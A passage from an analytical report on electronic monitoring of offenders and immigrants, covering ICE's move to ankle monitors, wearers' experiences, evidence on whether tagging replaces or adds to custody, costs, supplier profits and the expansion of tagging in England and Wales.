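The share in the last row is approximate because it divides the July count by the April enrolment. But enrolment had barely changed since February, and the share would be below 25% only if enrolment had exceeded 212,000 by July. The share of participants on ankle monitors therefore rose by about 16 percentage points in a year while the programme stayed almost the same size, which makes this an unusually clear example of monitoring becoming stricter without covering more people.

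The chairman of GEO Group, BI's parent company, told investors in August 2026 that the number of people on ankle devices had more than tripled, from 17,000 in 2025 to 54,000, according to Scripps News' *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*. ICE's figures show a smaller increase, by a factor of about 2.2 since July 2025, or 2.7 since the administration's first count of 20,012. The company and the agency nearly agree on the recent number and differ mainly on the starting one. The complaint against the memo says the number nearly tripled after June 2025, but ICE's counts do not support that.

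ICE says officers still decide case by case. That is hard to reconcile with what the official in Virginia said, but about seven in ten participants still had no ankle monitor 13 months after the memo. Officers may have been using their discretion, or BI may not have had enough devices. The Inquirer's report describes much of BI's stock as old and in poor condition.

The memo also changed what people could expect for following the rules. A federal watchdog found in 2022 that ICE generally moved people who complied to lighter devices and fewer check-ins. Immigrants and lawyers now describe the opposite. Paola, a Honduran mother of two, said BI staff put her on an ankle monitor even though she had attended every hearing and completed every check-in on the app. This seems a strange way to encourage compliance. Robert Gable had wanted monitoring to reward good conduct, and ICE's older practice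 did so to some extent.

The memo could affect so many people so quickly because they were already in the programme. Through the app, ICE had a list of people who had agreed, under some pressure, to report when told. ICE has since extended ankle monitors to some people new to the programme. In the summer of 2026 it called in hundreds of Haitians in Ohio who had held Temporary Protected Status, a legal protection from deportation that the administration had just ended. Many left wearing ankle monitors.

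### What wearers describe

Immigrants in the San Francisco area told Daly that their monitors made it hard to find or keep a job. A lawyer told Medill on the Hill that ICE put a client, a single mother, on a monitor although she had attended her check-ins for five years, and that she then lost at least one job. In New York, a man named Diallo told Documented (2025), a news site for immigrants, that he was looking for work and did not feel comfortable with the device. He said ICE had never explained why he had to wear it.

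The monitor weighs about as much as a phone. Former BI employees and wearers say it is prone to faults, its battery runs down quickly, and it sometimes leaves bruises or rashes. It can also be hard to explain at home. When Paola's six-year-old son asked about the black box on her ankle, she told him it was nothing serious.

The women suing ICE over the memo, mostly working mothers, report pain, bleeding, lost sleep, anxiety and depression, according to the Amica Center (2026), which represents them. Many have missed work because of appointments or faulty devices, and some have been unable to get medical care or look after their families. The family of a 20-year-old Haitian man who died in what they say was a suicide told Scripps News that the monitor contributed to his despair.

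The most widely quoted numbers come from a survey that the Cardozo School of Law published in 2021. In it, 90% of respondents said their ankle monitor had harmed their physical health (from aches and excessive heat to more serious problems), and 20% had received electric shocks. The report's subtitle was *Ending the Use of Electronic Ankle Shackles*, so it was advocacy as well as research.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to all 53,000 wearers, because lawyers and journalists mostly meet people who are having trouble, and someone whose monitor merely annoys them has little reason to answer a survey or join a lawsuit. ICE has given TRAC only totals, so outside researchers have no list to draw a random sample from. Still, accounts from different cities and years describe much the same pain, stigma and trouble at work, and some of the physical complaints come from people who used to work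 for the manufacturer. These harms are clearly real, but nobody knows how common the serious ones are.

### The case for closer tracking

According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Biden promoted the programme as more humane than detention and as the best way to make sure migrants attended their appointments. Even an ankle monitor can be much better than being locked up. The Trump administration's case is more about control. Officials say, correctly, that GPS lets them follow people more accurately than the SmartLINK app, which confirms where someone is at a check-in but is of little help once they stop responding.

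Whether more accurate tracking gets more people to court is much less clear. The Cardozo report found that 98% of immigrants released without ankle monitors attended all their hearings and ICE check-ins, compared with 93% of those who wore one. Opponents say this suggests that monitors may be counterproductive. But ICE says it considers criminal history and past compliance when choosing a device, so the people on ankle monitors were probably more likely to miss appointments in the first place.

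*Hankinson Written Testimony* (Hankinson, 2025), submitted to a committee of the House of Representatives, reports that 70% of the people who absconded from the programme between November 2014 and December 2020 had been on GPS ankle monitors. Whether this means wearers were more likely to abscond depends on how many participants wore the devices. If 70% of everyone in the programme did, then wearers absconded at the average rate.

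Sources also disagree about how large the problem is. Kocher writes that typically over 99% of people on SmartLINK complied with its requirements, which would leave almost nothing for an ankle monitor to improve. The American Immigration Council, an immigrant rights group, found that 83% of immigrants outside detention attended all their hearings between 2008 and 2018. About one in six therefore missed at least one hearing, so closer supervision could in principle help. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows what an ankle monitor adds to the app.

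The argument for GPS is probably strongest at the end of a case, when someone who has lost has an obvious reason to disappear. Claire Trickler-McNulty, a former ICE official, told Michigan Public in *The human and financial costs rack up as immigration detention expands* (2026) that many people on monitoring comply with deportation orders and hand in their devices when they leave. She also said that researchers have not properly studied how well monitoring works at this stage. But the memo also covered participants whose asylum claims were still pending, like Paola, who expected the monitor to make it easier for ICE to find and deport her if she lost.

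Protecting victims is a better reason for continuous tracking, but it applies mainly to the criminal courts. If a court bars a violent man from his former partner's street, a GPS tag can show whether he has gone there. The benefit depends on how fast someone responds, as the Denver killing showed. A late alert may help to convict the man, but it will not have protected anyone. Most people in ICE's programme have no particular victim to stay away from, so protecting victims cannot justify putting all of them on ankle monitors.

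ICE's expansion of ankle monitoring could help settle whether the monitors affect court attendance. ICE has put them on many people who had been complying for years, and some field offices have used them far more than others. Lawyers say they cannot work out why. Researchers could compare attendance before and after June 2025 at the offices whose use of monitors changed most and least, but they would need ICE to release individual records.

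## Did tagging replace prison or add to it?

Tagging has done both, often within the same programme. A tag replaces custody if the wearer would otherwise have been locked up, but adds to the state's control if the wearer would otherwise have gone home with only a court date or a probation appointment. The device and its rules may be identical in both cases. We can only tell them apart by knowing what the judge would have done without tags, which courts do not record.

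### The custody calculation

Whether a programme reduces time in custody depends on how many tagged people go to jail for a breach, and for how long. It also depends on how many would have been in custody without the tag, and for how long. The average change per tagged person is:

(share who go to jail for a breach × days they serve) − (share who would otherwise have been in custody × days they would have spent there)

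Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of tagged people are jailed for a breach and serve 60 days, an average of 12 days per tagged person. If 40% would have spent 90 days in custody without the tag, tagging avoids an average of 36 days per person, so custody falls by 24 days per person. If courts instead tag lower-risk people, only 10% of whom would have spent those 90 days in custody, tagging avoids 9 days per person but breaches still add 12, so custody rises by 3 days per person. With these breach figures, tagging reduces custody only if more than about 13% of tagged people would otherwise have been in custody.

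In the first case, the number of people in custody falls even though 60% of those tagged would otherwise have been free. A programme can therefore put more people under supervision and still reduce the jail population, so its critics and defenders may both be describing it accurately.

Published figures on breaches rarely help with the calculation. The Scottish Government's *Electronic monitoring: uses, challenges and successes*, a research review, describes a study of 217 case files in England. Only two files had no recorded breach and more than half had over 50, but most breaches were minor, such as being out during curfew hours, and never became formal breaches. The number of breaches is therefore a poor guide to how many people go to jail for them. Prison Policy Initiative's *Not an alternative* reports that 94% of the people who failed on a tag in Los Angeles County between 2015 and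 2021 went back to jail for technical violations rather than new arrests, but the calculation needs a share of everyone tagged, not just of those who failed. For England and Wales, even the number of breaches that lead to enforcement is unknown.

Tagging seems most clearly to replace prison when it is used for early release, because the people tagged are already in prison. Someone serving three years under the Sentencing Act 2026 spends 73 days on a tag instead of in prison. If breaches add back 12 days in prison per person, as in the example, custody falls by 61 days per person.

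But it is not clear that tagging itself reduced the time people spent in prison. People whom probation staff exempt from the tag still get out early, so the tag may not shorten an individual prisoner's stay at all. It may still have greatly reduced prison time overall, because Parliament might not have agreed to release so many people without the promise of tags.

### Why jail and prison totals cannot settle the question

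The number of people on tags in the United States grew nearly fivefold between 2005 and 2021, while the number in jails and prisons fell by 16%. Tagging may not have caused that fall, because jail and prison numbers also depend on arrests, sentencing laws and, in 2020, the pandemic. Zhang and colleagues at the Vera Institute found no consistent pattern in local figures.

| Place | Period | People on tags | People in jail |
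|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 2020 to 2021 | 594 to 783 | 1,762 to 1,517 |
| Detroit | 2020 to 2021 | 1,236 to 1,746 | 749 to 1,195 |
| Portland, Oregon | Mid-2019 to mid-2020 | 106 to 47 | 1,072 to 674 |
| Salt Lake City | 2019 to 2020 for tags, March to June 2020 for jail | 317 to 116 (over the whole year) | 2,254 to 1,236 |

Officials in Portland limited new tags to nine a month while the district attorney was cutting the jail population. In Salt Lake City, the tagging programme took its participants from the jail, so releasing people outright left fewer to tag.

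Most places with high tagging rates in 2021 also had high jailing rates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many places do not use tags to reduce their jail populations. Their figures are good evidence against the claim that more tagging generally goes with less jail, but they don't establish how full those jails would have been without tags. A county with severe judges might fill its jail and also tag many people, and without tags those people might go home or to jail. Detroit's rise also began from the low point of the pandemic, when its jail was unusually empty.

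Whether tagging has replaced jail in San Francisco may depend on which inmates are counted. The number of people tagged while awaiting trial has risen by 308% since 2020, and the jail holds fewer people awaiting trial, according to the Harvard Gazette's *San Francisco has fewer pretrial detainees in jail. But at what cost?* Yet Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that the city's jail population was higher than before tagging expanded. Both could be true, since jails also hold people serving sentences and the comparisons may start from different years.

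Totals can at least set an upper limit on how much custody a programme replaced. In November 2022 ICE was monitoring about 340,000 people and detaining about 30,000. It was holding about 55,000 in August 2019, and returning to that level would have made room for about 25,000 more people, or 7% of those being monitored. Unless ICE could have found far more beds than that, over nine in ten of the people it was monitoring would have been out of detention that day even without monitoring.

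### The early programmes and the Canadian study

Early tagging programmes chose people who seemed unlikely to cause trouble. *Electronic Monitoring in Canada* (Bonta, Wallace-Capretta and Rooney, 1999), a review of the evidence, cites a programme in Marion County, Indiana, that accepted 216 of the 1,088 people referred to it. In another American programme it cites, about nine in ten participants had committed drink-driving or traffic offences.

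Defenders of these programmes argued that they had to start with low-risk people to win public trust, and could then move on to people who would otherwise have gone to prison. Pride, Inc., one of the largest and longest-running programmes, did not make that shift. Traffic and liquor offenders made up 94.2% of its participants at the start and 91.7% seven years later.

Courts do jail low-risk people, so an offender's low risk does not prove that they would have been free without the tag. But even a jail sentence could be lighter than tagging. In Kentucky, some offenders turned down the tag because they knew the jail was overcrowded and would release them early.

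Bonta and colleagues followed 262 tagged men in British Columbia, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland for a year after they finished their programmes. They compared these men with 240 prisoners and only 30 probationers, matched on risk, according to the summary in Public Safety Canada's *The electronic monitoring of offenders* (1999). After controlling for risk, they found that reoffending was about the same in all three groups. They took the similarity between tagged men and probationers as support for the view that tagging tends to widen the net of correctional control.

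This inference is weak because similar reoffending rates don't show what the courts or prisons would otherwise have done with the tagged men. The tagged men also reoffended at about the same rate as the prisoners, and that doesn't show that the prisoners would otherwise have been free. The similar rates do suggest that many of the tagged men could safely have been on probation.

How each province chose people is better evidence of whether tagging replaced prison. British Columbia and Newfoundland tagged men who were already in prison, so the tag probably got many of them out sooner. Some might have come out early anyway, because the prisons could already grant temporary absences. Net-widening was a much greater risk in Saskatchewan, where judges added the tag to probation, but the study did not measure how many of those men would otherwise have gone to prison.

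One apparent benefit of the Canadian programmes was that tagged men in Newfoundland were more likely than untagged probationers to stay in a treatment programme. Among higher-risk offenders, 31.6% of those who received treatment reoffended, compared with 51.1% of those who did not. A much later study by Correctional Service Canada, *The impact of electronic monitoring on correctional outcomes* (2019), links monitoring itself to a lower risk of return to custody.

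### Half and half in Cook County

The best estimate of net-widening comes from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In June 2013, during a jail overcrowding crisis, the county introduced a bond that let defendants leave jail without paying if they wore a radio-frequency tag and stayed home except for approved trips. Over the next two and a half years, 29% of the bonds judges set were of this type.

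Rivera (2022), in *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, studied what the new option replaced. The economist's method, set out in Rivera (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix*, compares the shares of defendants in jail and on release before and after June 2013. Suppose judges used to release 40% of defendants and jail 60%, and then released 25%, jailed 45% and tagged 30%. If the mix of defendants stayed the same, half of the tagged group came from those whom judges would have released and half from those they would have jailed. (These percentages are also invented.)

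Rivera told Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, that the real split was "around fifty-fifty" (*Analyzing the Effects of Electronic Pretrial Monitoring*). The method relies on the mix of defendants staying the same. Some defendants in the earlier period were also tagged, because judges could attach tags to some cash bonds until late 2012. Still, this is a direct estimate of the number that matters, which most other studies of net-widening lack.

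Half the wearers would otherwise have been in jail, so the programme very probably reduced the time people spent in custody before trial. If jail stays for breaches were about as long as the stays the tags replaced, more than half of all wearers would have had to go to jail for a breach to cancel that reduction. In Rivera's data, 18% of tagged defendants had a new case of any kind before trial. Others may have gone back to jail without a new case, but the total seems very unlikely to have reached half. The programme also put thousands of people under house arrest who would otherwise have been free while they waited for trial.

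Rivera then estimated how tagging affected each of these groups. Seven judges took turns running the county's central bond court, one per day, on an irregular schedule, and neither they nor the defendants could choose who saw whom. Some judges used tags much more than others, so two similar defendants could get different treatment just because they were arrested on different days. Comparing such defendants removes most of the bias that comes from judges tagging the people they trust. The main sample has 51,348 felony cases from July 2013 to December 2015.

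| Outcome for tagged defendants | Compared with release | Compared with jail |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a court date | 5.5 points less likely | 7 points more likely |
| New case before trial | 7.1 points more likely | 16 points more likely |
| Sentence of incarceration | No clear difference | 4.9 points less likely |

The comparison with jail is roughly as expected, since people in jail have little opportunity to miss court or commit crimes outside. The extra offences were mostly minor, and Rivera concludes that tagging is probably an adequate substitute for jail.

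Tagging led to more new cases than release did, although it was meant to prevent them. Part of the increase came from charges for breaking bond rules or for "escape", which rose by 4 points. More than half of the cases with such a charge included no other crime. Charges for drug crimes and misdemeanours also rose in this estimate, perhaps because the authorities detect more of what tagged people do. But a second method, meant to cover a wider range of defendants, found slightly fewer low-level cases. Both methods found more charges for violations and fewer missed court dates.

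On assumptions that Rivera calls very generous, tagging the average defendant rather than releasing them without a tag prevents less than $10,000 worth of crime. The effect could be close to zero, and it is smaller for people judges were inclined to release anyway. In the 2025 appendix, which extends the period to May 2017, tagging also compares less favourably with both alternatives once misdemeanour cases are included. An official review by Cook County (2022) notes that other places supervise similar low-risk defendants without tags.

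The even split also affects the savings. Rivera puts the cost at about $15 a day for a tag and $150 for jail. Over 100 days, tagging someone who would have been in jail saves $13,500, and tagging someone who would have been free costs $1,500, so the average saving is $6,000 per person. But a jail still has to pay for its staff and buildings when one prisoner leaves. Rivera cites research suggesting that an empty place saves only about a fifth of the average cost in the short run, or $30 a day. At that rate the average saving is zero, although the comparison is a little unfair to tagging, which has fixed costs too. One study found that tagged bail in Scotland cost more than custody.

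Illinois has since changed some of the rules that affect this calculation. Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring*, a 2025 report from a group that campaigns on the courts, lists a higher standard for escape charges and guaranteed credit against any later sentence for time spent on a tag. The higher standard should reduce days in custody by sending fewer people to jail for breaches, and the credit should do so by shortening later sentences.

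### Do tags get people to court?

Rivera's result on court attendance is more convincing than most because it compares similar people. Chicago Appleseed's *Cook County Electronic Monitoring Review* says that 82% of tagged defendants attended every court date, and that tagging makes no meaningful difference to attendance. The 82% figure cannot support that conclusion because it has no comparison group. In Seminole County, Florida, fewer than 1% of tagged defendants missed court, but that figure also lacks a comparison group, so it cannot show that tags work. The attendance figures for immigrants on ankle monitors had the same problem.

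Rivera estimates that tagging in Chicago cut missed court dates by about 45% compared with release. This may have little to do with tracking, since wearing the device could itself remind people of their court dates. Rivera cites research in which text-message reminders also greatly reduced missed court dates, so a court that only wants people to attend should probably try those first. The Chicago result may not apply everywhere, because Zhang and colleagues cite several rigorous evaluations that found no significant improvement in attendance from tagging.

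### Tagging compared with prison

Much of the research instead compares reoffending among people who serve time on a tag with reoffending among those who serve it in prison. The simplest comparisons are almost useless. In a Spanish study covered by the Scottish Government's review, none of the 53 people released on tags reoffended, while nearly 38% of a comparison group who stayed in prison did. It is much more likely that the authorities picked very safe people than that tagging cut reoffending from 38% to nothing.

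Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2009), in *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring*, dealt with this problem by using the random assignment of detainees to judges in Argentine courts. Judges with different ideologies differed widely in how often they tagged similar people. About 22% of former prisoners reoffended, compared with 13% of those who had been tagged. Argentina provided no other supervision or support with the tag, so a rehabilitation programme could not have caused the difference.

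In *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, Williams and Weatherburn (2022) used a similar design to study about 16,500 cases in New South Wales, Australia. Non-violent offenders served a custodial sentence either at home on a tag or in prison, depending partly on which judge they happened to get. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Williams and Weatherburn report that tagging reduced the share who reoffended within two years from 58% to 42%, and from 64% to 21% among people under 30. The reduction lasted five years overall and eight years for the younger group.

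The estimate for younger offenders is large enough to call for some caution, but half that effect would still be impressive. Tagging was only part of the Australian program, which also included tailored rehabilitation and intensive supervision. The figures apply to people whose sentence depended on which judge they got, and may not hold for those every judge would have sent to prison.

Henneguelle, Monnery and Kensey (2016) tested tagging as a replacement for prison in France, studying 2,827 offenders, 457 of whom served their sentences on tags. According to the Scottish Government's review, tagged offenders reoffended 9 to 11% less over five years than similar prisoners and were 18% less likely to return to prison. The benefit was greatest for people who had to work and who received visits from officers while tagged. The researchers matched the groups on recorded characteristics, so hidden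 differences, such as remorse, are more likely to have affected the results than if offenders had been randomly assigned to judges.

A Swedish study of 260 people released early on tags also found significantly less reoffending over three years than among people who served their full terms. English research from 2011 found that people released early on home detention curfew were no more likely to reoffend than similar prisoners who did not qualify, though apparently no less likely. That would still be a good result for a government trying to relieve pressure on its prisons.

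*A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders* (Belur, Bowers and colleagues, 2020) brought many of these studies together. The College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders* (2017), a guide for British police, summarises an earlier version of the review. That version found 33 studies, 17 of which had enough data to combine. Overall, tagged people reoffended slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four of the 17 studies found significant decreases in reoffending and two found significant increases.

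The overall average is not very informative because it combines studies that compare tagging with prison and studies that compare it with ordinary supervision. Three studies that compared tagging instead of prison with tagging after prison found significantly less reoffending when the tag replaced prison. This fits the results from Argentina, Australia and France. One explanation is that prison makes people more likely to reoffend because they lose their jobs and meet other criminals. If so, the benefit comes mainly from staying out of prison, and the tag itself may have little effect.

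None of this research shows how many people on an ordinary tagging programme would otherwise have stayed out of prison, because the Argentine and Australian studies compare tagging with custody. Supporters of a new scheme can fairly cite these studies if the scheme takes people out of prison. If it tags people who would otherwise have been on probation, it spares nobody prison, so most of the reason to expect less reoffending disappears, and so do the savings. Williams and Weatherburn estimate that tagging saves the public close to $30,000 per offender, but only because that offender would otherwise have been in prison.

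### The case for tagging people who would have been free

Some people support tagging even for those who would not have gone to prison. *A step in the right detection*, from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argues that redesigned monitoring could suit hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of people already under supervision in the community. Its case depends on how well officials respond to the data, and it calls for rigorous trials first. On this view, adding supervision is acceptable if it prevents enough crime.

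A large Florida study compared 5,034 tagged people with about 267,000 others under community supervision and found that the tagged group was 31% less likely to breach the conditions of their sentences. Three studies in the review by Belur and colleagues found that tagged sex offenders committed significantly fewer crimes than untagged ones, but there was no significant difference for the broader category of "high risk" offenders. Tagging costs more than ordinary probation, and in Cook County its benefits over release were small and uncertain.

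A state could test whether judges use tags in place of jail by making tags available in some courts but not others, chosen at random, and comparing how many similar defendants each group of courts sent to jail. Randomly choosing which probationers wear a tag would only test whether tags prevent crime.

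## Why did tagging keep expanding?

Full prisons are the biggest reason for the recent growth in England and Wales, but they cannot explain why ICE moved tens of thousands of people from a phone app to ankle monitors. The other usual explanations are low cost, suppliers' profits, better devices, officials' fear of blame and weak opposition. Each explains a different part of the growth, and some explain very little.

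### Pressure on prison places

Ministers themselves attribute the expansion to prison overcrowding. When the government defended early release in October 2026, it said it had inherited a prison system "on the brink of collapse", and that doing nothing would have forced the police to stop making arrests, according to Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*. Between September 2024 and October 2025, 48,931 people left prison under an earlier scheme that released them after 40% of their sentence. Ministers also doubled the maximum time on home detention curfew to 365 days to free more cells. The Howard League (2026) accepts that overcrowding drove the expansion, and blames the ministry for letting the prison population reach record levels.

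Pressure on prison places explains the start of the expansion less well. Officials launched the programme in January 2021, when the pandemic had cut the prison population to about 78,000, roughly 5,000 fewer than a year earlier. They expected prisons to fill up again, but the National Audit Office also points out that the contracts with Capita and other suppliers were due to expire in April 2024, so officials had to buy a new service anyway. The government also wanted to make as much use of tagging as it could.

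Some of the newer growth will not free any prison cells. The government has set aside up to £175 million to expand tagging between 2026 and 2029, including £23 million for growth unrelated to the Sentencing Act. The Act also removed a restriction that let courts tag people on bail only if they would otherwise have been in custody.

Rising detention has not so far led ICE to expand its monitoring programme. In November 2025 GEO Group, the private prison company whose subsidiary BI runs the programme, predicted that detention centres would fill up and force the government to monitor more people. It expected the number to rise from 181,000 to 465,000 within two years, according to Bloomberg's *GEO Group Sees Ankle Monitor Growth in Trump Immigration Push* (2025). Detention peaked in early 2026, but the programme still had about 181,000 people in April, though the forecast runs until late 2027.

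### The price of a tag

Monitoring one person in England and Wales costs an average of £4,900 a year, or about £13 a day. A prison place costs more than £50,000 a year, so tagging looks like good value even if only some of the people tagged would otherwise be in prison.

The £4,900 includes probation's costs but not those of the police or the courts. Police chiefs estimate that the changes to tagging will cost forces about £20 million more a year, and forces told the National Audit Office that they had received no extra money to cover this. A judge who orders a tag does not pay for the officers who respond when the wearer breaks curfew. Tags therefore probably look cheaper than they are to the people who order them, which would encourage their use.

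Saving money doesn't explain why ICE recently put more people on ankle monitors. GEO's chairman, George Zoley, told investors in August 2026 that "the app is far less expensive than the ankle monitors", Scripps News reported. At mid-2025 prices, an ankle monitor costs $1.78 a day more than the app. The number of people on ankle monitors rose by about 28,600 over the following year. If all of them had switched from the app, ICE's costs would rise by nearly $19 million a year.

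England made a similar choice when it moved towards GPS. Nellis (2017) argued in *Shaping the Future of Electronic Monitoring in England and Wales* that radio-frequency tags were simpler and cheaper than GPS, and that nobody had shown GPS to be better for penal purposes. A low price may help explain how many people authorities monitor, but not why they keep choosing closer tracking.

### What suppliers want

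Ankle monitors and similar devices are GEO's highest-margin business, according to Bloomberg. In September 2025 BI won a new ICE contract initially valued at $1.02 billion, and by August 2026 ICE had committed $228.5 million under it. According to NPR's *Private prisons announce $1.4 billion in revenue as immigration detentions climb* (2026), Zoley told investors that ending Temporary Protected Status for Haitians could bring a "significant increase" in the number of people in the programme, most of them on ankle monitors.

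Sarah Decker, a lawyer at the Robert and Ethel Kennedy Human Rights Center, told Scripps News that profit was "really the reason why this rule is implemented". The Department of Homeland Security says money has nothing to do with it.

Zoley's remarks show that GEO benefits from the policy, but not that GEO caused it. He was telling shareholders what he expected a customer to do. GEO is also the largest private operator of ICE detention centres, so it could earn money from many of the same people if ICE detained them instead. To show that profit drove the switch, we would need something like correspondence in which GEO pressed ICE to make it.

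Britain has better evidence of how badly suppliers can behave. In July 2013 Chris Grayling, then justice secretary, told Parliament that G4S and Serco had charged the government for tagging people who were back in prison, had left the country or had died. Together the two companies repaid nearly £180 million. In later settlements, subsidiaries of both accepted responsibility for fraud that hid their true profits from the Ministry of Justice.

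The overcharging shows that suppliers had a financial interest in the number of people tagged. But it involved billing for people who were not tagged, so it does not show that the companies persuaded courts to tag anyone.

The scandal did not keep Serco and G4S out of tagging for long. Capita took over the service, but in October 2023 the ministry gave the monitoring contract back to Serco. The ministry bought the tags from Allied Universal, whose monitoring business used to belong to G4S. The two contracts are worth £505 million, including possible extensions.

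A supplier can also profit by doing less for each person. Serco planned from the outset to cut costs, partly by sending one officer instead of two on more visits, which would have almost halved its field workforce. Delays disrupted this plan, and the ministry has since agreed to pay Serco up to £48 million extra over the life of the contract, including up to £6 million to keep staff on for busy periods as the Sentencing Act takes effect.

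### What new devices made possible

Some uses of tagging, such as showing that a wearer was near a burglary or enforcing a drinking ban, need newer technology. Officials are now developing a system that would link a victim's device to the offender's GPS tag and raise an alert if the offender came too close.

But the history of GPS tagging in England suggests that wanting a device, or even having one, is not enough to make tagging expand. In 2012 the think tank Policy Exchange suggested tagging 75,000 people a day by 2020, up from about 15,000, a figure that Nellis thinks may have been exaggerated. The Ministry of Justice planned to replace radio-frequency tags entirely with a specially designed GPS tag. The ministry ran no pilots, fell out with one manufacturer, then dropped the next and paid it £4.4 million. By March 2017 it had spent £60 million without achieving any of the intended benefits.

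GPS tags became available nationally in 2018, but the number of people on tags doubled only after officials began the expansion programme in 2021 and the government set a target. New devices affected which conditions authorities could enforce, but the growth also depended on a political decision.

Evidence that tagging worked did not drive the expansion either, according to Nellis and earlier researchers. The Ministry of Justice published three evaluations in 2025, after it had already reached its target of tagging 25,000 people. In these evaluations, radio-frequency tags were associated with reoffending rates about 8 percentage points lower for people on suspended sentences and 11 points lower for people on community orders, although a separate analysis of court reconvictions found smaller differences. These results may reasonably encourage ministers to continue tagging, but they came too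 late to explain most of its growth.

### Fear of blame

In South Korea, one crime clearly led to wider and longer tagging. In February 2010 Kim Kil-tae, a convicted sex offender, abducted and killed a 13-year-old girl in Busan. Kim had no tag because he had been convicted before the tagging scheme existed. At the end of March, about five weeks after the abduction, the National Assembly passed the 2010 amendment, which extended tagging to murderers and some earlier offenders and raised the maximum time on a tag from 10 years to 30. Politicians might have made these changes eventually, but the murder surely explains why they acted so quickly.

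A crime by someone already on a tag gives judges who fear a repeat more reason to use jail, and gives the authorities more reason to tighten the rules for people being monitored, but neither response puts more people on tags. In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged a man on an ankle monitor with setting a woman on fire on a train in Chicago. Three months earlier, Cook County prosecutors had asked a judge to jail him over an alleged attack on a hospital social worker, and the judge had released him on the monitor.

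So fear of blame should increase tagging mainly when the alternative is letting someone go without a tag. This fits Rivera's estimate that about half of the people tagged in Cook County would otherwise have been free. But the estimate would also fit if judges sincerely believed that the tags would prevent crime, and nobody can tell from the number of orders which motive they had.

England's new presumption in favour of tagging probably adds to the pressure on probation staff to tag. If an officer decides against a tag and the person then commits a serious crime, the officer's reason will be on file, whereas an officer who follows the default has much less to explain.

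### Little opposition

Many people see a tag as a soft punishment. That could weaken opposition to tagging, because someone who thinks tagged offenders are getting off lightly is unlikely to worry that the state is controlling them too much. But a reputation for leniency can make the public angry about early release, and ministers try to counter that reputation. In October 2026 the government promised "the toughest-ever controls" on people leaving prison, including more tagging.

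The better-supported explanation is that tagging appeals to people who want different things. Researchers led by Anthea Hucklesby interviewed people across many agencies in England and Wales, and all of them expected and welcomed more tagging. Nellis quotes the team's conclusion that tagging "fits or can be made to fit many purposes". He also suggests that people who carry phones and accept that companies can locate them are no longer shocked when the state tracks an offender. That would not explain why Germany, where people also carry phones, has made unusually little use of tags.

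Even critics in England mostly ask for a better service. In response to the 2026 audit, the Howard League said public safety depended on properly resourcing and managing the shift to tagging. Four years earlier, HM Inspectorate of Probation's *The use of electronic monitoring as a tool for the Probation Service* had found tagging "underused and in need of improvement". A minister could easily answer both criticisms by spending more on tags.

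### Growth despite a failing service

England's programme kept expanding despite performing badly in 2024, so good performance was not a condition for growth. When Serco took over that May, 1,200 visits to fit, check or remove tags were overdue, and by October the backlog had reached 7,000. Serco had introduced a new computer system before it fully understood how the work was done, and the first early releases under the 40% scheme had come in September. The backlog fell below 400 in November, but most of Serco's main results stayed well below target until the following summer.

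The previous government signed the tagging contracts, but the backlog peaked three months after the new government took office. The ministry's claim that it "inherited a failing tagging system with record backlogs", quoted in *Watchdog sounds alarm on MoJ's tagging ambitions* (Dunton, 2026), is therefore only partly fair.

Visits now happen on time more often, but many still fail. The success rate after two attempts rose from 45% in 2025 to 62% in early 2026. Some failures are outside Serco's control, because about a quarter of the orders it receives contain an error, sometimes in the address.

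Officials also did not know how many people were going unmonitored. In March 2026 they were reviewing about 8,900 untagged cases, 24% of everyone who should have had a tag. In July the ministry put the number of unmonitored people at about 5,450. It had counted 27,847 people as monitored at the end of June, so roughly one in six of those who should have been monitored were not. HM Prison and Probation Service had set 15% as a tolerable level.

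The records are worst on what happens after an alert. A review for the ministry estimated that tags produce between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year. The width of that range mostly reflects poor data, not differences in how wearers behave. Staff have to look at every alert. Between 10% and 50% lead to a report to the police, probation or the Home Office, and only 20% to 27% of those reports have a recorded outcome. Nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action".

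Police told the National Audit Office that courts often respond to a breach of bail by imposing the same conditions again. The auditors could not check this because nobody routinely analyses the outcomes. They concluded that expanding the system before fixing it would increase the risk to the public. Their head, Gareth Davies, urged the ministry to deal with the problems first, but the government began its new release scheme on 1 October.

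Later that month the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates published an inspection that found many of the same faults. In the 180 cases inspectors examined, only 55% of GPS and radio-frequency tags were fitted promptly, and about one person in five waited more than two weeks, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* (2026). In nearly one case in ten, the person had no equipment assigned as late as five months after monitoring should have begun. Inspectors also found that weaknesses they had identified in 2022 remained.

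Under a Metropolitan Police pilot for people on court bail, officers will not act on a curfew breach or a flat battery lasting less than an hour unless the person poses a particular risk. The force expects this to cut the number of breaches that need police action by more than 15%. This is probably sensible, since someone who gets home 20 minutes late is rarely dangerous. The pilot also shows that courts can order more monitoring than the police can enforce.

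Ministers probably kept expanding tagging because its failures are much less visible than a shortage of prison cells. When prisons fill up, the courts and police have nowhere to put people, and the problem is obvious within days. When Serco fails to fit a tag, usually nobody notices unless the person commits a crime. When someone does complain about a missing tag, the natural remedy is to fit more of them. After a woman told The Guardian that her violent former partner had left prison without a promised GPS tag, the ministry replied that it was expanding monitoring and tagging more people before release.

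### An open policy

Ministers announced the expansion and said it was meant to relieve crowded prisons, so they can fairly object to calling it "creep". Nellis describes the failed GPS plan of the 2010s as secretive, the work of a few senior people in the ministry. The later expansion was more open and put more people on tags.

The government's plan to expand tagging was public, but that doesn't mean the decision was well informed. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Probation "being set up to fail" by government electronic monitoring plans* reports the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's warning that the government was going ahead without a clear strategy. The committee expected the number of people on tags to double to about 48,000. That figure seems to add the 22,000 extra people expected over a whole year to the number wearing a tag on a single day, so even a parliamentary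 committee may have misread the size of the published plan.

### Which causes the evidence supports

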